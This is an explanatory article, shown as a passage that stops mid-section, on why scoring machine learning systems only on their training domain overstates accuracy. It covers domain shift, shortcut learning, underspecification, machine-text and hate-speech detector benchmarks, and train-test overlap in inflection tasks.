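# Why testing machine learning systems only on their training domain inflates reported accuracy, across languages and datasets

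## What a test score from the training domain measures

Machine learning builds programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that sorts e-mail into urgent, normal and spam, a developer collects thousands of messages, pays people to label each one, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a function f until its outputs match most of the labels. Here x is an input (a message), y is its correct label, and f(x) is the label the system predicts. The messages used to adjust f are the training data. A lookup table could label those same messages correctly, so the developer scores the finished system on other labelled messages that were kept out of training, called the held-out test data.

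Usually a script shuffles the messages and puts, say, 80 percent into the training set and 20 percent into the test set. This is called a random split. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, an appendix to their textbook on language processing, add a development set, which developers use to compare versions of a system so that they leave the test set untouched until the end.

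Most current language systems are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of unlabelled text, for instance by guessing hidden words. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on labelled data for one task. Researchers typically then test the model on a random split of that task's data, as Hupkes and colleagues (2022) note in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (natural language processing). Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024) ran an unusually wide test in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages, on English examples of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on translations of the test data into 196 languages.

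Many of the best measurements in this field come from shared tasks, research competitions in which teams build systems for a problem set by the organisers, who score every system on the same test data. In the SANCL shared task of 2012, for example, each team had to build a single parser (a program that recovers the grammatical structure of a sentence) that could handle reviews, weblogs, answers to questions, e-mails and newsgroup posts.

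### The usual scores

Accuracy is the share of test items that a system gets right. In an example by Jurafsky and Martin, a mail sorter labels 268 of 367 messages correctly, an accuracy of 73 percent. A useless system can have high accuracy. In their other example, a pie company wants to find tweets about its pies, which make up 100 of a million tweets. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99 percent accurate but finds none of the 100.

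Precision and recall look at one class at a time. The mail sorter marks 19 messages as urgent, and 8 of them really are, so its precision on urgent mail is 8/19, or 42 percent. The test set holds 16 urgent messages, of which the sorter finds those 8, so its recall is 50 percent. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For urgent mail this gives 46 percent. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two numbers, so a system with perfect precision and 10 percent recall has an F1 of 18 percent, where an ordinary average would give 55 percent.

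A macro-average is the mean of several scores, each counting equally. The sorter's precision is 0.42 on urgent mail, 0.52 on normal mail and 0.86 on spam, so its macro-average is 0.60. Pooling all the decisions before computing precision gives a higher figure, 0.73, because most of the messages are spam. Multilingual competitions usually average over languages or datasets. A system that scores 90 on English and 50 on Wolof has a macro-average of 70, even if the test contains many more English sentences.

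### What the score estimates

Think of a source of data, such as one newspaper in one decade, as a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y): some inputs, with their correct labels, turn up often in that source and others rarely or never. The expected accuracy of a system f on that source is

A(P) = probability that f(x) = y, for (x, y) drawn from P.

Computing A(P) directly would require every text the source could ever produce, so researchers estimate it on a test set of n items, dividing the number of correct answers by n. If the items are independent draws from P and the developers did not use them in building f, each item has probability A(P) of being answered correctly, so the expected measured accuracy is exactly A(P). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) sets out this reasoning in terms of the error rate, 1 − A(P), and remarks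 that nearly all empirical evaluation in machine learning depends on it.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to P. If Q is another source, such as tweets when P is a newspaper, then A(Q), the accuracy on Q, is a separate quantity, and a score on test items from P estimates it well only by chance.

A bigger test set does not help with this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a large unseen population of questions and gives the standard error of a measured accuracy a as

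√( a(1 − a) / n ).

At 90 percent accuracy, the standard error is 3 points with 100 test items and 0.3 points with 10,000. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it shrinks from roughly ±6 points to ±0.6. A larger test set from the training domain gives a more precise estimate of A(P), the accuracy on that domain, but does not reduce the gap between A(P) and A(Q), the accuracy on a different domain.

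Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo-hosting site, similar upload dates and the same instructions to the labellers. With 10,000 new images, the sampling error was at most about one point, yet models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images than on the old ones. The best model fell from 83 to 72 percent. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder. Since accuracy can drop this much even on a test set carefully built to match the original, a narrow error bar on the original score is a poor guide to accuracy on data from a source that nobody tried to match.

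Miller's treatment of grouped questions supports the same conclusion. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and those questions are not independent. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If a test set comes from one newspaper but is used to estimate accuracy on newspapers in general, all the items fall into a single group, which gives no information about how much accuracy varies between groups. Miller's formula then gives a standard error close to zero because the deviations within that group cancel out, not because the estimate is precise.

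### Domain and domain gap

A domain is the kind of source that data come from, defined by its genre, topic, medium, period and method of collection. In-domain evaluation scores a system on held-out data from the same source as its training data, as a random split does. Out-of-domain evaluation scores it on data from a source that its task-specific training did not include. The qualification "task-specific" matters because a pretrained model's pretraining data may well have included unlabeled text similar to the test source.

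If S is the training source and T another source, the domain gap of a system is

A(S) − A(T)

for the same system on the same task, or the corresponding difference in F1 or whatever score is in use. In practice researchers estimate both terms from test sets, so the gap has an error bar of its own.

The domain gap is easy to confuse with the better-known gap between training and test accuracy. Suppose a part-of-speech tagger, which marks words as nouns, verbs and so on, correctly tags 99 percent of its training words, 97 percent of held-out words from the same newspaper, and 89 percent of words from Twitter. The 2 points between 99 and 97 are the training-test gap. They arise because the tagger has fitted details of particular training sentences, and training on more text from that newspaper would normally shrink them. The 8 points between 97 and 89 are the domain gap, though part of it may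 arise because tweets are harder for any system to tag. A tagger can have no training-test gap and still have a large domain gap, so comparing training and test scores, the usual check for overfitting, will not reveal it. The domain gap can also be negative, because the other source may be easier to tag.

### What can change between domains

A source's distribution over inputs x and labels y factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y). Two sources may differ in any of these four factors, and each difference corresponds to a different kind of problem.

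The inputs can change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its section *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the program hasn't trained on images that look like it. In language, the inputs can change in vocabulary, spelling, sentence length or subject matter.

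The frequency of the labels can change while each class looks as it did before. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of diagnosing a disease that becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. The system's recall on each class doesn't change, but its accuracy can, because accuracy is the average of those recalls, weighted by how common each class is. The mail sorter above has a recall of 50 percent on urgent mail, 60 percent on normal mail and 80 percent on spam, and its accuracy is 73 percent because 251 of the 367 test messages are spam. In an office where 50 percent of the mail is urgent, 40 percent is normal and 10 percent is spam, its accuracy would drop to about 57 percent. Precision can fall much further when the class of interest is rare.

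The rule that links input to label can also change between domains. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. A sentiment classifier trained on software reviews and given only that phrase will mislabel the mascara review, and the better it has learned its training domain, the more likely it is to make this mistake. One remedy they describe is to add a domain marker to the input, so that the same phrase from two domains becomes two different inputs, which can have different labels.

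The names for these changes are not consistent. Most writers call the change of inputs "covariate shift". *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) and *Dive into Deep Learning* use "label shift" for a change in label frequency and "concept shift" for a change of rule, while Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for the change of rule, so readers have to check which meaning is intended. Switching between real data sources also tends to cause several of these changes at once. Going from newspaper text to social media changes the words, probably the mix of labels, and often the annotators and their instructions.

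### When a score is inflated, and when it is not

Suppose a tagger labels 97 percent of words correctly on held-out text from the newspaper it was trained on. That score measures its accuracy on that newspaper's text and does not show how accurate the tagger is on English in general. The score is inflated when people read it as accuracy on English and the tagger is less accurate on other text. This can happen even if the experiment contains no errors.

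*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats earlier ones on a benchmark, and that few of them care about the benchmark's particular texts for their own sake. They are therefore tempted to read the score as a measure of more than performance on those texts.

Readers can easily overlook which sentences a test score covers. Relation extraction systems pull facts out of text as triples, such as Microsoft, founder, Paul Allen, and leading systems reached an F1 of 90 percent or more on New York Times data. But Saini, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *90% F1 Score in Relational Triple Extraction*, pointed out that the usual experiments left out every sentence that contained no triple, whereas most sentences in ordinary online text probably contain none. The original scores were correct for sentences already known to contain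 a triple, but when the researchers put the other sentences back and reran nine of the systems, F1 fell by about 10 to 15 percent on one dataset and 6 to 14 percent on another.

*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a worse case. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. When the start-up asked for help, it was warned that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Testing on a random split of those samples would have given a very high score, but that score would have measured only how well the classifier distinguished those patients from those students.

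The in-domain score is the right one for many uses, because the system will run on the same source that supplied the test data. If a newspaper wants to tag its own archive, held-out articles from that archive are the proper test, and a poor result on tweets is irrelevant. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a cat detector that controls a cat door, whose maker expects it to meet the same sort of pictures in use as in training. The source has to match in period too, though. Spammers change their messages once a filter starts to catch them, so a spam filter that stays with one mail provider can still end up outside its training domain within months.

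### Where one domain ends and another begins

Comparing scores across sources requires deciding what counts as another source, and language researchers have never agreed on that. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, formally define a domain as a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution over them, but acknowledge that in practice people use the word loosely for whatever a given dataset contains. They ask whether Twitter is one domain or a set of subdomains. Their best example is the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, the classic training data for English parsers. Researchers have almost always treated it as plain newswire, but it also contains reviews, some literary prose and, as Ruder and colleagues (2016) add in *Towards a continuous modeling of natural language domains*, lists of stock prices.

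Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, suggested treating a dataset as a sample from a space whose many dimensions include dialect, topic, genre and the writer's age or gender. A domain is then a region of that space with fuzzy edges. People's judgements seem to support this view. Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, had twelve annotators label about 9,100 English sentences for genre and topic, with three annotators per sentence. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everybody agrees. Agreement on genre was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for five-sentence passages. Agreement on ten broad topics was 0.52 for both. Some of the confusion came from lack of context ("Is that all that's left?" came from fiction, but all three annotators labelled it conversation).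 However, academic, biographical and textbook prose remained hard to tell apart even in the longer passages.

A bare claim that a test was "out-of-domain" tells a reader little, and it can be false. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents sorted into categories such as letter, budget and resume. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of the collection, reports that several studies tested classifiers on document types supposedly absent from it, although the budget category already contained receipts and the resume category business cards. The researchers could hardly have known this, because the dataset's creators never published definitions of the categories. Hupkes and colleagues found this problem often enough to create a separate class, "assumed shift", for studies that assume training and test data differ without checking.

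Sometimes no one outside the developer's team can check whether a test was in-domain or out-of-domain. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), a study of models that developers share on public websites, found that most came without any statement of their training data, which made this hard to determine. A usable out-of-domain claim therefore has to include the training and test sources and what differs between them, such as the genre, the decade, or the people who wrote the labels. For example, "Trained on newspaper reports, tested on product reviews, same annotation guidelines" is enough for a reader to judge which other uses the result might apply to.

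## Shortcuts that work only in the training domain

Accuracy can fall outside the training domain because the new texts are harder or contain many words the system has rarely seen. It can also fall because the system never learned the task. If the training source contains a feature that makes the right labels easier to predict, the system will usually learn to rely on it. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the right answer in the training domain but is not part of the task. The blood test, for example, would have used age as a shortcut to tell patients from students.

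### How a system learns a shortcut

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells machine-written recipes from human-written ones, and in the training collection the machine-written recipes have numbered steps while the human-written ones are in paragraphs. (RAID, a real collection discussed below, had this flaw.) Training adjusts the program's internal weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. Putting weight on the feature "contains a numbered list" removes nearly all the errors, so further training does little to make the program use subtler features, such as word choice. The developer then tests the program on recipes held out at random from the same collection. The numbered-list cue works on them too, so the score is excellent. But on a food blog whose human authors like numbered steps, the program would tend to label their recipes as machine-written.

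An in-domain test can favor a system that performs worse in other domains. In a hypothetical task with two equally common labels, one feature, the cue, matches the correct label in 95 percent of cases in the training domain but only 50 percent elsewhere, which is no better than chance. Another feature, the signal, matches the correct label in 75 percent of cases in every domain. On the in-domain test, a system that follows the cue scores 95 percent and one that follows the signal scores 75 percent, so a developer who relies on that test chooses the first. Outside the training domain, the first system's score falls to 50 percent, while the second still scores 75 percent.

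If the two features make their mistakes independently, a learner that can use both still does best in the training domain by always following the cue. In that domain, the cue makes the label it points to 19 times as likely as the other one (0.95/0.05), and the signal makes its label 3 times as likely (0.75/0.25). When the two disagree, the odds are therefore 19 to 3 in favour of the cue. Always following the cue scores 95% in the training domain and 50% elsewhere. The learning has not failed, and more data from the same source would only confirm the rule.

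Training data from other sources help if there are enough of them. Suppose a share q of the training examples comes from the original domain, and the rest come from places where the cue agrees with the label half the time. The cue then agrees with the label in a fraction 0.5 + 0.45q of all training examples, which is below 0.75 when q is less than 5/9. Below that threshold, a learner that cannot tell the sources apart does best by following the signal, which scores 75% everywhere. Anyone who tests the new system on held-out data from the original domain will see accuracy fall from 95% to 75%, and may well conclude that the extra data did harm.

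Most tasks offer more than one real signal, so a model that relies on a shortcut seldom falls to chance outside its training domain. For example, a model might have three independent signals, each right 75 percent of the time, and a shortcut cue that is right 95 percent of the time in the training domain and 50 percent elsewhere. The most accurate rule in the training domain follows the cue unless all three signals contradict it, when the odds are 27 to 1 in their favor against 19 to 1 for the cue. This rule scores 95.6 percent in the training domain and 70.3 percent elsewhere. A majority vote of the three signals, which ignores the cue, scores 84.4 percent in both.

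### Equal scores, unequal systems

In these examples, the systems' in-domain scores differ but rank them in the wrong order. Sometimes the scores do not distinguish the systems at all. The classic demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The training data were MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. One shortcut for this task is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This gives the right answer for "Finally she turned back to him", which implies "She turned to him", but the wrong answer for "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

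All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small output layer. On 9,815 held-out pairs from the same source, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two of them gave the same label to 93 percent of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then ran the copies on HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts of this kind. The copies scored 93 to 98 percent on HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer, but 5 to 55 percent where it gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Some of the widest ranges were on very simple pairs, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the copies scored from 0 to 66 percent.

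HANS consists of constructed sentences that swap nouns such as "doctor" and "lawyer" far more often than real text does, so these figures do not predict how much accuracy the copies would lose on real text. They do show which rule each copy had learned, which the MNLI scores did not. On the pairs where the shortcut fails, the copies averaged only 28 percent. Experiments with artificial tasks had already produced similar spreads. In one by Weber and colleagues (2018), which McCoy and colleagues cite, 50 copies of a network all scored above 99 percent in-domain, but in the most variable case their scores on other data ranged from almost 0 to more than 90 percent.

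McCoy and colleagues suspected that training can reach many different solutions with equally low error, and that chance decides which one a given copy reaches. Later work supports this. If the possible weight settings form a landscape whose height is the training error, a trained model sits at the bottom of a valley. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues (2022) sorted the 100 copies by valley and got essentially the same two groups as when sorting them by their word-overlap scores on HANS. One group had learned something about sentence structure, while the other treated a sentence roughly as a bag of words, so the spread in HANS scores was not just noise.

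In-domain scores can be more spread out than they were on MNLI. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a much smaller paraphrase recognition task. After allowing for chance in the test sample, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. A single run of the larger model is therefore weak evidence even about the training domain.

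D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many systems with equally good held-out scores in the training domain. These systems can behave quite differently in use, and which one a developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of patients' risks from their health records.

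Underspecification and shortcuts often occur together but are different faults. In the worked example the training data favour the wrong rule, whereas in an underspecified problem they fit two or more rules equally well. For example, one system might follow a cue that gives 95 percent accuracy in-domain and 50 percent elsewhere, while another follows a feature that gives 95 percent everywhere. Both have the same accuracy on the training source, so no test set from that source can show which is better, however large it is. A company that retrains its classifier every month with a fresh random seed could see a steady in-domain score while accuracy on other sources rose and fell.

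### Detecting machine-written text: the COLING 2025 tasks

Programs that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text are useful for studying both effects because researchers have recently scored them under both conditions. A workshop at COLING 2025, a computational linguistics conference, ran one shared task with no new kinds of test data and another with many.

The first of these, Task 3, used the RAID collection. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues built it (*RAID*, 2024) after noticing that many detectors were advertised as at least 99 percent accurate but few had been evaluated on a shared test. They found that existing detectors failed easily on text from unseen language models. In Task 3, by contrast, all eight domains (news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts and so on) and all eleven text-generating models in the test data also appeared in the training data (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues,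 *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, 2025). Only the articles were new, and the organisers checked that none appeared in both sets.

The score was the share of machine-written texts that a detector caught while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the human-written ones. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors. Five of these, from the teams Leidos and Pangram, caught more than 99 percent, and the best caught 99.4 percent. One team entered two detectors that it had not trained on RAID, and they caught 57.1 and 56.5 percent. This comparison is limited because those two detectors were unusual in being designed to spot a change of author within a text, and several detectors that were trained on RAID scored even lower. The organisers also set the flagging threshold separately for each domain, using human-written texts from that domain. A teacher or editor checking a text of unknown origin does not have a threshold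 calibrated this way.

The numbered recipes come from this collection. Dugan and colleagues noticed them when they inspected the data, along with line breaks that appeared in human-written abstracts but not in machine-written ones. A detector trained on the original data scored 92.67, and the same detector trained after the organisers had removed the most obvious of these traces scored 89.67. That is the loss within RAID, and a detector that relies on such traces could lose far more on a site where people number their recipes. The organisers left open whether such traces explain the 99 percent scores.

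*GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) merged three existing collections, removed repeated texts, and divided the rest at random into training and development sets, so the development score is an ordinary in-domain score. The test set came from other sources. In the English track, it included kinds of text that the training data did not cover, such as e-mails, blogs, game reviews and speeches, and new collections of kinds that it did, such as student essays and peer reviews. Some of the text generators were also new, including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, though GPT-4o was not. Of the 15 test languages in the multilingual track, six (Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Kazakh, Norwegian and Vietnamese) had appeared nowhere in the earlier data. Dutch and Spanish had appeared only in an intermediate set, whose labels the organisers released when the final test began.

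The organisers' baselines give the cleanest measurement because the same systems were run on both kinds of data. The English baseline scored 96.2 percent accuracy on the development set and 74.9 on the test set, and the multilingual one fell from 95.2 to 74.7. On the intermediate set they scored 83.1 and 84.7. A little of the loss could come from the mix of labels, because 62 percent of the development texts were machine-written but only 51 to 53 percent of the test texts were, and a detector that leans towards "machine" loses accuracy when fewer texts are machine-written. Most of the 20-point drop must have other causes. The best teams reached a macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes) of 83.07 in English and 79.16 in the multilingual track, against 73.42 and 74.16 for the baselines. Only 14 of 36 English entries beat the baseline, and only seven did in the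 multilingual track.

The loss in accuracy varied widely across the English sources. On peer reviews, which the training data also contained, the baseline was right 92.2 percent of the time and the winning team 97.2 percent. On essays from IELTS, an English exam for non-native speakers, the baseline was right 63.4 percent of the time, although the training data contained more than 40,000 student essays. Wang and colleagues point out that native speakers had written the human essays in training. A detector can learn what a native speaker's essay looks like and then do poorly on essays by non-native speakers, even though both are student essays.

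On MixSet, the source of the e-mails and speeches, the winner scored 48.0 percent and the last-place team scored 82.3 percent, which the organisers call surprising. A simple explanation is that about 83 percent of the MixSet texts were machine-written, so a program that labels everything "machine" would score almost the same as the last-place team.

The effect of unseen languages on accuracy probably depends on the system. The organisers report that scores decline significantly on unseen languages, and the winning team's accuracy, averaged across languages, does fall from 78.2 percent on the nine languages seen before to 73.6 percent on the six new ones. But the baseline's rises from 74.3 to 81.4 percent. In *Nota AI at GenAI Detection Task 1*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), who came third, report a marked drop on unseen languages during development and describe a separate component they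 built to deal with it.

The test data also differed between languages in genre and generator. For instance, the Hindi texts were all news and the Norwegian texts were all from Wikipedia. *CEAID* (2025), a later benchmark for Central European languages, therefore calls any comparison between languages in this task inherently biased. For Hebrew, German and Norwegian, the number of test texts equals the number of human-written texts collected, and several lower-ranked systems scored under 2 percent on Hebrew, so those three test sets may well have contained only human text.

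The training data included Italian, yet the baseline and 18 of the 25 ranked teams all scored exactly 52.9 percent on the Italian test texts. The likely reason is that all 4,174 Italian texts in the training set were machine-written, so detectors learned to treat the language itself as a sign of machine writing. All 1,843 Italian texts in the development set were also machine-written, so the random split could not have revealed this shortcut. The organisers collected 2,800 machine-written and 2,800 human-written Italian texts for the test, and 5,296 remained after they removed duplicates and very short texts. If all the removed texts were human-written, a detector that labels every Italian text "machine" would score 2,800/5,296, or 52.9 percent.

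### Both conditions on the same data

The gap between the 99 percent in Task 3 and the 75 to 83 percent in Task 1 is only suggestive evidence that new domains lower performance, because the two tasks used different texts, teams and scoring measures, and Task 3 calibrated its thresholds by domain. Later work has compared training domains and new domains on one dataset.

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 successor of BERT, on FAID, a collection of academic texts labeled as human-written, machine-written or mixed. FAID has separate test sets for a new subject domain, new generators, and both together. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of their detector and two earlier ones.

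| Detector | Nothing new | New domain | New generators | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-DetectAIve | 94.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| FAID's own detector | 95.6 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 66.6 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 93.7 | 72.7 | 92.7 | 67.7 |

The three systems lie within two points of each other on familiar data and 20 points apart on the new domain. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by one point on new generators and by 21 on the new domain. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned it further on a small labelled sample from the new domain, its accuracy there rose back to 91.5 percent, so the new texts were not much harder in themselves. The detector had learned distinctions that did not carry over to them, as one would expect from shortcuts.

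They also trained a detector on each of four collections and tested each one on all four. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of human texts, the detectors caught on average 88 percent of the machine-written texts in their own collection and 31 percent in the other three. The twelve cross-collection results ranged from 3 to 89 percent. A detector can have a high AUROC on another collection and still miss most of its machine-written texts. The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.92 on FAID, meaning that it scored a random machine-written text above a random human-written one 92 percent of the time, but it caught 4 percent of FAID's machine-written texts at the 1 percent threshold.

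The reason is that some human-written texts got very high scores. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues trained on nine of the ten domains in a collection called MAGE and tested on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The detector labelled most of the human-written texts from the unseen domains as machine-written, many with near-certainty. This is the more harmful kind of error when the text is a student's essay. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), which traces detectors' decisions to individual features of the text, concludes that a detector's verdict should not serve as proof of misconduct. It also reports that the features that best separate the classes in-domain degrade most when the domain changes, and that simple linear models had lower peak accuracy but performed more reliably in other domains. The cue and the signal in the worked example behave the same way.

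The largest recent competition of this kind, SemEval-2026 Task 13, asked for detectors of machine-written code. The 500,000 training snippets were solutions to algorithmic exercises in Python, C++ and Java, with more than 90 percent in Python (*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026). The test set added five other programming languages and two new domains, research code and production code. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, tried to stop their model from relying on surface features, for example by randomly dropping parts of the input during training, but its macro-F1 still fell from 0.993 on the validation data to 0.845 on the test set. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, limited training to a single cautious pass over the data to avoid overfitting to the training domain, and reached 0.789. The organisers'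 baseline, built on the code model CodeBERT, scored 0.305.

In *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeBERT to detect machine-written code. They report an F1 of 0.9935 on the training data, almost the same as Chauhan and Nur's validation score, but only 0.353 on unseen languages and domains. Recall there was 88 percent and precision 22 percent, so humans had written nearly four out of five of the snippets that the detector flagged. These figures imply that at most about a quarter of the test snippets were machine-written, compared with 52 percent in training, so part of the fall in F1 reflects the changed base rate. Still, the in-domain score gave little indication of how the detector would perform on the test set.

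Competition organisers have begun to test detectors of machine-generated text on data that does not match their training data. *DeSegMa-IT at EVALITA 2026* (Puccetti, Pedrotti and Esuli, 2026) describes an Italian task designed this way because high published accuracies often came from unrealistic conditions, such as knowing the text generator in advance.

### Hate speech: one dataset against another

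Hate-speech detection has a similar problem, and research groups also disagree on what counts as hate speech. Each group collects posts from a given platform and period, often by searching for particular words, and labels them by its own guidelines.

In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of a multilingual model on one hate speech dataset for each of 14 languages, then tested every copy on all 14 test sets. They did this with three models. The newest, Gemma-4-4B, had an average macro-F1 of 87.6 when the training and test data came from the same dataset and 54.8 when they came from different ones. The training sets, and most of the test sets, held roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. On a test set balanced this way, random guessing scores about 50. The lowest cross-dataset scores were 35, close to the 33 that a model would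 get by giving every post the same label.

Some language pairs did far better than the average. The Urdu-trained copy scored 84 on Hindi, the same as the Hindi-trained copy, and 80 on Bengali, where the Bengali-trained copy scored 78. The English, French and Spanish copies scored between 80 and 83 on one another's data, though each scored 9 to 16 points higher on its own language. Bokaei and colleagues found that similarity between the two languages predicted success best, with a rank correlation of 0.46, followed by overlap in the years when the data were collected, at 0.35.

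Language and dataset always changed together, however, so the results don't show how much of the loss comes from each. The English, French, Spanish and German data all came from compilations by the same researchers and covered the same years, which may have helped transfer among those four as much as any relatedness between the languages. Bokaei and colleagues read through the errors and found that detection of explicit hate, with slurs and threats, transferred even between distant languages, while detection of sarcasm and allusions to local history mostly did not. The Urdu dataset had many explicit slurs, and the model trained on it often missed sarcastic Bengali posts that the Bengali-trained model caught. Slurs are a reasonable clue to hate speech, but testing on a dataset full of them overstates the ability of a model that has learned little else.

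Part of the loss comes from differences in what counts as hate. To make their datasets comparable, Bokaei and colleagues counted only posts labelled as hate and treated merely offensive ones as harmless. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), which merges 16 datasets, counts offensive posts as hate wherever a dataset had a separate label for them, and warns readers to bear this in mind when comparing datasets. Flagging a crude insult that doesn't target anyone's ethnicity, religion or sex is therefore correct in the second study and wrong in the first, so no model can be right in both. This is the change of rule illustrated by the earlier "it doesn't run" example, and avoiding shortcuts would not remove it.

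In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared hate speech detectors on different sources of text while keeping the language fixed. They ran publicly available detectors on existing academic datasets and on 240,000 tweets drawn at random from everything posted on Twitter on 21 September 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet. The researchers measured average precision, which summarises how well a system ranks hateful posts above others. Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 40 percent on the academic datasets and 9.4 percent on the random tweets.

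The comparison overstates the loss of skill. Only 0.7 percent of the random tweets were hateful, a far smaller share than in most academic collections. A system that ranks posts at random has an average precision equal to the base rate, so 9.4 percent is more than ten times better than chance. But rarity does not explain the whole drop. Among the 50 posts that the best model for each language or country ranked as most hateful, about a third were offensive but not hateful, and political hate was among the most frequent kinds in the random sample.

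The drop also varied widely. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google, fell from 58.9 to 10.1 in English but only from 40.1 to 37.7 in French. Even the 40 percent may be too high. The academic test data combined all the existing hate-speech datasets in each language, and the detectors had presumably been trained on some of them, so some of the test posts may have been in their training data.

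## Test items that overlap with the training data

Exact copies of training items in the test data are the crudest kind of overlap and the easiest to check for. They may have inflated the hate-speech detectors' scores, and the organisers of the RAID task checked for them. Such a check misses looser kinds of overlap. Two sentences from one news report share names and rare words, two reviews by one author share turns of phrase, and two forms of one verb share a stem. Randomly splitting individual items spreads these related items across the training and test data, so a system can get a test item right partly by reproducing what it stored from a related training item.

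Even when groups of related items are small, a random split leaves most test items with a relative in the training data. If every item belongs to a group of k related items and 80 percent of all items go into training, a test item has at least one relative there with probability 1 − 0.2^(k−1). This is 80 percent for pairs, 96 percent for groups of three and 99.8 percent for groups of five. Let r be the share of test items with such a relative, a₁ the system's accuracy on those items, and a₀ its accuracy on equally hard items without one. The measured accuracy is r·a₁ + (1 − r)·a₀. On new words, documents or authors it would be a₀, so overlap adds r(a₁ − a₀) to the score.

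Unlike a shortcut, which works throughout the training domain, overlap helps only with the particular words, documents or authors in the training data, so it can inflate a score even when the system will run on its training domain. For example, a random split of this year's sentences from a newspaper mostly tests a tagger on articles that also have sentences in the training set, but next month's issues will contain new articles. The argument that a held-out score estimates A(P) assumed independent draws, and sentences from the same article are not independent.

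### Inflection in 103 languages

This overlap is best documented for inflection, the task of producing the form of a word for a given tense, case or number. SIGMORPHON, a research group on the computational study of word structure and sound, has run shared tasks on inflection since 2016. Each item consists of a lemma (the dictionary form of a word), a set of grammatical features, and the inflected form. Given the lemma "hug" and the features "verb, past", for example, the system has to produce "hugged", letter for letter.

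For *CoNLL-SIGMORPHON 2017 Shared Task*, Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues (2017) collected inflection tables in 52 languages, 47 of them from the English edition of Wiktionary. They drew 12,000 forms per language, favouring those that are frequent in Wikipedia. The first 10,000 became the largest training set, and the organisers shuffled the last 2,000 and split them evenly into development and test sets. Training forms were therefore somewhat more frequent than test forms, unlike in a purely random split. The organisers did not keep the forms of each lemma together, so forms of the same lemma could appear in both the training and test sets.

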